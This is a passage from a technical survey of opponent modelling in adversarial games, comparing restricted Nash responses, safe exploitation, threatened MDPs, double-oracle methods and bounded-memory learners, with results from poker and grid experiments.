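The middle policy has two thirds of the best response's gain and one third of its risk. Not every game has a policy with such a favorable ratio. In Uther and Veloso's example with the 20/30/50 opponent, the solution switches directly from the minimax mix to the first move at p = 0.83, and for mixtures between the two, gain increases in constant proportion to risk.

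Every restricted Nash response is also the best policy against the model among all policies that are no more exploitable. A policy that earned more against the model with at least the same security level would score higher on the objective, so it would have displaced the restricted Nash response as the solution. A designer can therefore choose an acceptable exploitability and adjust p until the solution meets it. Johanson and colleagues note that an earlier method, which searched directly for the best policy within an exploitability limit, was too slow for anything much larger than rock-paper-scissors. Their own method only requires solving a modified game, in which a hidden coin toss at the start decides whether the opponent has to follow the model.

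In a long Markov game, a single toss would give the player a reason to infer the result from the opponent's moves, so its policy would depend on the history. Tossing a new coin at every step avoids this. Minimax Q-learning or value iteration can then use the matrix entries

p Σ σ(o′|s) Q(s, a, o′) + (1 − p) Q(s, a, o), summed over o′,

and solve the linear program as before.

### The poker results

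Johanson and colleagues tested their method on two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes and about 9 × 10¹⁷ game states. They merged similar hands to get a smaller game with 6.45 × 10⁹ states, and modeled seven poker programs from records of their play, typically five million hands each. For each program they computed a best response and a restricted Nash response, choosing p so that the restricted Nash response could be exploited for about 100 millibets per hand in the smaller game. A millibet is a thousandth of the small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand.

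The table gives winnings in millibets per hand in the full game. "Near-minimax" is a program that approximates a minimax policy. The last three columns are averages over the six other modelled programs and the near-minimax program.

| Program modelled | Best response against it | Restricted Nash against it | Near-minimax against it | Best response against others | Restricted Nash against others | Near-minimax against others |
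|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | 85 | 36 | −167 | 37 | 59 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | 234 | 123 | −63 | 32 | 46 |
| A60 | 2,170 | 582 | 93 | −472 | 7 | 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 | 293 | 41 | −318 | 11 | 58 |
| S1239 | 106 | 111 | 70 | −11 | 52 | 54 |
| S1399 | 118 | 112 | 68 | −30 | 50 | 54 |
| S2298 | 33 | 31 | 17 | −2 | 57 | 62 |

The best responses lost on average to programs they were not designed for. Some of those programs were very weak. A60 loses over 2,000 millibets per hand to its own best response, but it beat all six best responses designed for other programs.

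The restricted Nash responses did far better against unexpected opponents, although in every row they earned less against them than the near-minimax program did. Whether they are a better choice than that program depends on how likely the model is to be right. Suppose the opponent is either the modelled program or one of the other seven, with those seven equally likely. The restricted Nash response then earns more on average than the near-minimax program if the probability of facing the modelled program is above a threshold, which ranges from 5% to 31% depending on the row. For the best response, the threshold ranges from 20% to 80%.

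None of these opponents had trained against the responses, so the test does not measure the worst case. The limit of 100 millibets applies to the smaller game, and an opponent might win more in the full game by using distinctions that the smaller game omits.

Johanson and colleagues also built two adaptive players, one using restricted Nash responses and the other using best responses. Each player had four responses, to PsOpti4, A80, S1399 and S2298, and chose among them during a 1,000-hand match according to how well each had done so far. Against two independently developed programs that neither player had a model of, the restricted Nash player won more than the near-minimax program, and the best-response player did badly. Adapting during play was not enough to protect the best-response player, because all four of its responses were fragile.

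### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted Nash response with p high enough to exploit the model usually risks earning less than the value of the game. In a repeated game, a player can sometimes exploit its opponent without this risk. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) bases its condition for this on gifts, which are opponent actions that let a minimax policy earn more than the value of the game. The player may deviate from minimax play as long as it never risks more than it has already gained from gifts.

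The player can follow this rule by keeping a balance k, which starts at zero:

1. Among the policies with exploitability of at most k, play the one that earns the most against the opponent model.
2. Observe the opponent's action, and add to k the policy's expected payoff against that action minus the value of the game.

The second step can reduce the balance by at most the policy's exploitability, so k never becomes negative. The player's expected total over any number of rounds is therefore at least the game's value times the number of rounds, even if the model is wrong.

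In Uther and Veloso's example, the value is about 292 and the minimax mix earns about 346 against reply A, so each time the opponent plays A, the player receives a gift of about 54. After one gift, the player can raise the probability of the first move from 0.53 to 0.71. Always choosing the first move risks earning 142 less than the value, so the player needs three gifts to cover it. Replies B and C are not gifts, because the mix earns only the value against them.

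Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, since the equal mix breaks even against everything. A player who knows that the opponent always plays rock therefore cannot exploit this without some risk. The same is true in the four-square pursuit game against an evader that always runs north, because the minimax pursuer still earns −1/2. An evader gives a gift if it fails to leave by an open exit that the pursuer cannot reach. Safe exploitation therefore requires an opponent that makes mistakes, not just one that is predictable.

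The method also requires the value of the game and a minimax policy. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, point out that these are typically available only for small games, and that strong poker programs rely on approximations. If the player overestimated every gift by ε, it could risk ε too much each round, and these errors could add up.

Other definitions of safety are less demanding. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) requires only that adapting to the opponent does not make a player more exploitable than it already was. The method in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* keeps a set of opponent strategies that probably contains the true one, and aims to stay above the minimax payoff with high probability. It covers Markov games with a finite number of stages, so it is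 closer to pursuit than the poker methods are.

### How much model error cancels the gain

*On the Usefulness of Opponent Modeling* (Lazaric, Quaresimale and Restelli, 2008) studied this question in Kuhn poker. The deck contains a king, a queen and a jack. Each player puts in one dollar, receives one card, and may bet one more dollar. A player who does not match a bet loses the first dollar. Otherwise, the higher card wins.

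They considered 1,000 fixed opponents, each defined by its probability of betting with each card, and calculated how much a player could win in three cases:

- No knowledge: the player considers only its own card.
- Perfect knowledge: the player also uses the opponent's policy to infer its card from its actions.
- Imperfect knowledge: the player does the same with a model that may be wrong by up to 0.1, measured as the straight-line distance between the true betting probabilities and the modelled ones.

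Perfect knowledge often increased winnings, but by widely varying amounts. The gain was small when the opponent's actions revealed little about its card. It could also be small against weak opponents whose actions revealed a lot, because the player was already winning a great deal from them. The opponents that were hardest to exploit did reveal information through their bets.

When the player's knowledge of the opponent was imperfect, the worst model within the error limit could leave the player worse off than having no model. The largest losses occurred against opponents for which even perfect knowledge helped little or not at all. Lazaric and colleagues looked for the largest harmless error but do not report a single threshold, and their results suggest that the threshold depends on the opponent.

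An error in the opponent model reduces the player's average winnings only if it changes the player's decision. Suppose the player has the queen, and the opponent always bets with the king and bets with the jack with probability j. If the opponent bets, it has the jack with probability j/(1 + j). Matching the bet wins or loses 2 dollars and folding loses 1, so the player should match if this probability is above 1/4, which happens when j is above 1/3. If j is 0.4 but the model estimates 0.3, the player wrongly folds and loses about 0.14 dollars more on average than by matching. If j is 0.8 but the model estimates 0.7, the player correctly matches the bet, so the same error doesn't reduce its winnings.

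Lazaric and colleagues then compared three Q-learners against a fixed opponent. The first ignored the opponent's action and learned fast, but its performance stayed lower. The second used the action from the start and did badly early on but better later. The third ignored the action until its estimate of the opponent's policy was accurate enough, and it learned fast and reached a high level of performance. Estimating the policy to an accuracy of 0.1 can take up to 75 observations with each card, or 225 hands, if the player always sees the opponent's card after the hand.

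The study measures how much a player gains by reading an opponent's actions, not how much it loses by giving up minimax play. A player with "no knowledge" in this sense can still adapt its play with each card to its opponent, unlike a minimax player.

### Beliefs about how an adversary reasons

An opponent that adapts to the player makes past frequencies a poor guide to its next move. Gallego, Naveiro and Rios Insua (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning under Threats*, introduced threatened Markov decision processes to deal with such opponents. The model replaces the adversary's unknown policy with the player's belief p(b|s), the probability it assigns to the adversary choosing action b in state s. The learning rule is

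A learner with a model of its opponent can update its action values by Q(s, a, b) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, b) + α (r + γ max_a′ Σ_b′ p(b′|s′) Q(s′, a′, b′)), where p(b′|s′) is the modeled probability that the opponent plays b′ in state s′.

This method is essentially opponent-modelling Q-learning if the player forms its belief by counting the adversary's actions. It adds a hierarchy of reasoning levels. A level-0 adversary does not react strategically to the player. A level-1 player predicts the adversary's actions from their past frequencies, and a level-2 player assumes that its adversary is a level-1 player. To predict such an adversary, the level-2 player also runs the learning rule from the adversary's side, using estimates of the adversary's rewards. Each additional level requires one more Q-table, so the computing resources needed grow in proportion to the number of levels.

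Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues tested this in an expanded version, *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019), on a game with two boxes, one worth +50 and the other −50. The adversary tracks the player's recent choices and puts the +50 in the box it considers the player less likely to open. An ordinary Q-learner averaged close to −20. A level-1 player that gave more weight to recent actions averaged about 0, and a level-2 player averaged about 40.

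The value of this game is 0, which the player can guarantee by tossing a coin. The level-1 player therefore did no better than minimax. The level-2 player did better by correctly predicting a predictable adversary, even though that adversary was not the Q-learner it had assumed.

Assuming that an adversary reasons at a higher level does not always help. A level-3 player exploited a level-2 adversary but failed to exploit a level-1 adversary, because it expected more sophisticated behaviour. Keeping models of both levels solved this problem. After each of the adversary's moves, the player adds one to the count of every model that predicted the move, then weights the models by their counts. Thompson sampling would instead draw one model at random.

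Gallego and colleagues did not compare their method with minimax Q-learning, arguing that it requires common knowledge of payoffs or of the game being zero-sum. This is not a strong reason, because minimax Q-learning needs only the player's own rewards and the adversary's actions, which their method also observes, and its guarantee holds whatever the adversary wants. Their level-2 player in the box game itself assumed that the adversary's rewards were the opposite of its own. They also did not train an adversary against the finished players, so the tests do not show how exploitable these players are.

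### Planning with a learned belief

In *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments*, Ružejnikov and Guy (2026) replace Q-learning with value iteration in threatened Markov decision processes. They test this on a race for two coins on a 7×7 grid, where 30% of moves go in the wrong direction. A player wins by collecting both coins, and the players draw if each collects one. The planner receives a reward of 5 for a win and −0.1 for every step.

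The table shows results for games without the optional move that pushes the other player away. Each row averages the last 100 of 40,000 games over 1,000 runs. The heuristic opponent always heads for the nearest coin.

| Planner has to learn | Opponent | Wins | Losses | Draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Heuristic | 18.5% | 11.5% | 70.0% |
| Opponent's policy | Heuristic | 16.8% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
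| Opponent's policy and transition rule | Heuristic | 5.0% | 16.1% | 78.9% |
| Opponent's policy | Q-learner | 40.6% | 1.4% | 58.0% |
| Opponent's policy and transition rule | Q-learner | 26.9% | 4.1% | 69.0% |
| Opponent's policy | Threatened Q-learner | 44.2% | 0.8% | 55.0% |
| Opponent's policy and transition rule | Threatened Q-learner | 38.2% | 1.7% | 60.2% |

Having to learn the heuristic's policy lowered the planner's win rate by less than two percentage points, while also having to learn the transition rule lowered it by almost twelve. The last four rows also suggest that using data efficiently helps. The threatened Q-learner models its opponent but has a larger table to fill, and it did worse against the planner than the ordinary Q-learner did. This fits Uther and Veloso's tournament, where prioritised sweeping beat every method that used its data less efficiently.

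Ružejnikov and Guy interpret the many draws against the heuristic as a sign that the planner avoids losing when it cannot win. But the rewards they describe are the same for a loss and a draw, so the planner had no reason to prefer a draw.

The planner also overestimates how well it will do against opponents that choose at random. Its value update picks the best action for each possible opposing action and then averages, as if it could choose after seeing the opponent's move. In Uther and Veloso's example with the 20/30/50 opponent, this gives 422.5 instead of the correct 332.5. The error disappears against a deterministic opponent such as the heuristic, once the planner has that opponent's policy.

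Ružejnikov and Guy excluded methods that assume a rational adversary, so their experiment included no minimax player. The results support planning over Q-learning, but they therefore give little evidence on whether to model the opponent or prepare for the worst case.

### Finding minimax policies with best responses

Planning a best response is also useful for a player that wants a minimax policy. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) considers a robot that chooses a path across a building while an adversary chooses where to hide sensors to try to watch it. Neither knows the other's choice. This is a matrix game with too many paths to list, but finding the best path is an ordinary planning problem when the probabilities of the sensor placements are known.

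Their double-oracle method starts with one strategy for each side and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the small matrix game in which each side can use only its listed strategies.
2. For each side, find the best response to the other's current mix among all possible strategies.
3. Add these best responses to the lists, and stop if both are already there.

When the method stops, neither player can gain from a strategy outside its list, so both players' mixed strategies are minimax strategies for the full game.

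In Uther and Veloso's example, suppose the lists start with the first move and reply A. The opponent's best response is B, and the player's best response to B is the second move. With both moves and replies A and B, the small game is worth 318, and the player chooses the first move with probability 0.44. But reply C reduces the player's payoff to 277, so the true value must lie between 277 and 318. Adding C gives the correct value of 292, and neither side has anything more to add.

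This small example ended up using every strategy, but in the robot problem most paths never enter the list. On a 54×45 grid with 328 possible sensor placements, the double-oracle method took 8.4 seconds and 47 rounds, while a direct linear program took 104 seconds. On a 135×113 grid with 92 placements, the double-oracle method took 18 seconds and the linear program took 8,713, although McMahan and colleagues say the linear program was slow on the larger grids partly because it ran short of memory.

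The robot cannot detect the sensors, so it never has to react to them. In a Markov game, each strategy on the list would be a complete policy. Littman's soccer game has 5⁷⁶⁰ deterministic policies per player. Value iteration can find each best response, but there is no guarantee that a short list will be enough.

PSRO (policy-space response oracles) extends the idea to games too large for exact planning. It trains each best response by reinforcement learning and estimates the payoffs between listed policies from simulated games. This makes the stopping rule less reliable, because training may fail to find a better response even when one exists. PSRO can also be slow to build a good collection of policies, which may be why its pursuers did so poorly in the *R2PS* tests.

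Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, try to speed up the search for such responses. They train a main player against a growing pool of opponents, including "exploiters" that learn to beat a frozen copy of it. An exploiter normally gets a reward only at the end of a game. The Minimax Exploiter gets an additional reward for reaching positions that the main player's own Q-values rate as bad for the main player:

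The expression is R(s, a) − αγ max_b Q_main(s′, b), where α is here a small weight. The last term is omitted at the end of a game.

In the fighting game *For Honor*, the Minimax Exploiter method produced 11 exploiters with a win rate of at least 85% in each of three 24-hour runs. Two methods with hand-designed rewards each produced 9 such exploiters in their best runs. The main player trained with the Minimax Exploiter also won 66% to 80% of 1,000 duels against each of the main players from the other three set-ups.

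Despite its name, the Minimax Exploiter looks for a best response to one frozen opponent. Its extra reward could lead it away from the main player's blind spots, the positions that the main player wrongly rates as good for itself. In an Atari boxing game, a simple reward for each landed punch worked better. As in the soccer tournaments, the win rates rank the main players but do not measure their exploitability.

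### Opponents that adapt

Methods that exploit a model of the opponent work best if the opponent's behaviour is stable enough to learn. In *Learning against opponents with bounded memory*, Powers and Shoham study repeated matrix games in which the opponent's action may depend on the last k rounds. To find a nearly best response, a learner may have to observe the opponent's reaction to every recent history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with k. If each player has five actions, each round has 25 outcomes, so there are 15,625 histories for k = 3 and almost ten million for k = 5. In a Markov game, the opponent's reaction may also depend on the state.

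Learning can be arbitrarily slow even when the opponent has a short memory. Suppose an opponent changes its behaviour after a particular move, but only with probability δ each time. The learner needs about 1/δ trials to distinguish it from an opponent that never changes, and there is no limit to how small δ can be. The bound that Powers and Shoham prove for their algorithm therefore depends on the lowest probability the opponent assigns to any action.

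Some opponents also punish exploration permanently. In the prisoner's dilemma, where two players do well by cooperating but each gains by defecting, an opponent may cooperate until the learner first defects and then defect forever. Another may always cooperate. The best response is to keep cooperating with the first and to defect against the second, but the learner can only tell them apart by defecting, after which the first will never cooperate again. No learning method can therefore guarantee the best-response payoff against both.

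In a zero-sum game, such a punishment cannot reduce the learner's future expected reward below the value of the game if the learner can switch to a minimax policy. Powers and Shoham's algorithm, Manipulator, includes this fallback. It first tests whether the opponent's play fits a strategy with memory k, and plays a best response if it does. If its average payoff later falls too far below the value it can guarantee, it switches to a policy that maximises its worst-case payoff.

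Manipulator did well across a wide range of games, but less well in the most adversarial ones, such as matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. In those games it cannot offer its opponent a mutually beneficial deal, and Powers and Shoham found that its model of the opponent gave it no particular advantage over other adaptive players. A form of Q-learning that they also tried, which includes recent history in the state, did better than Manipulator in zero-sum games by exploiting some of these players, but it had no guarantee comparable to Manipulator's.
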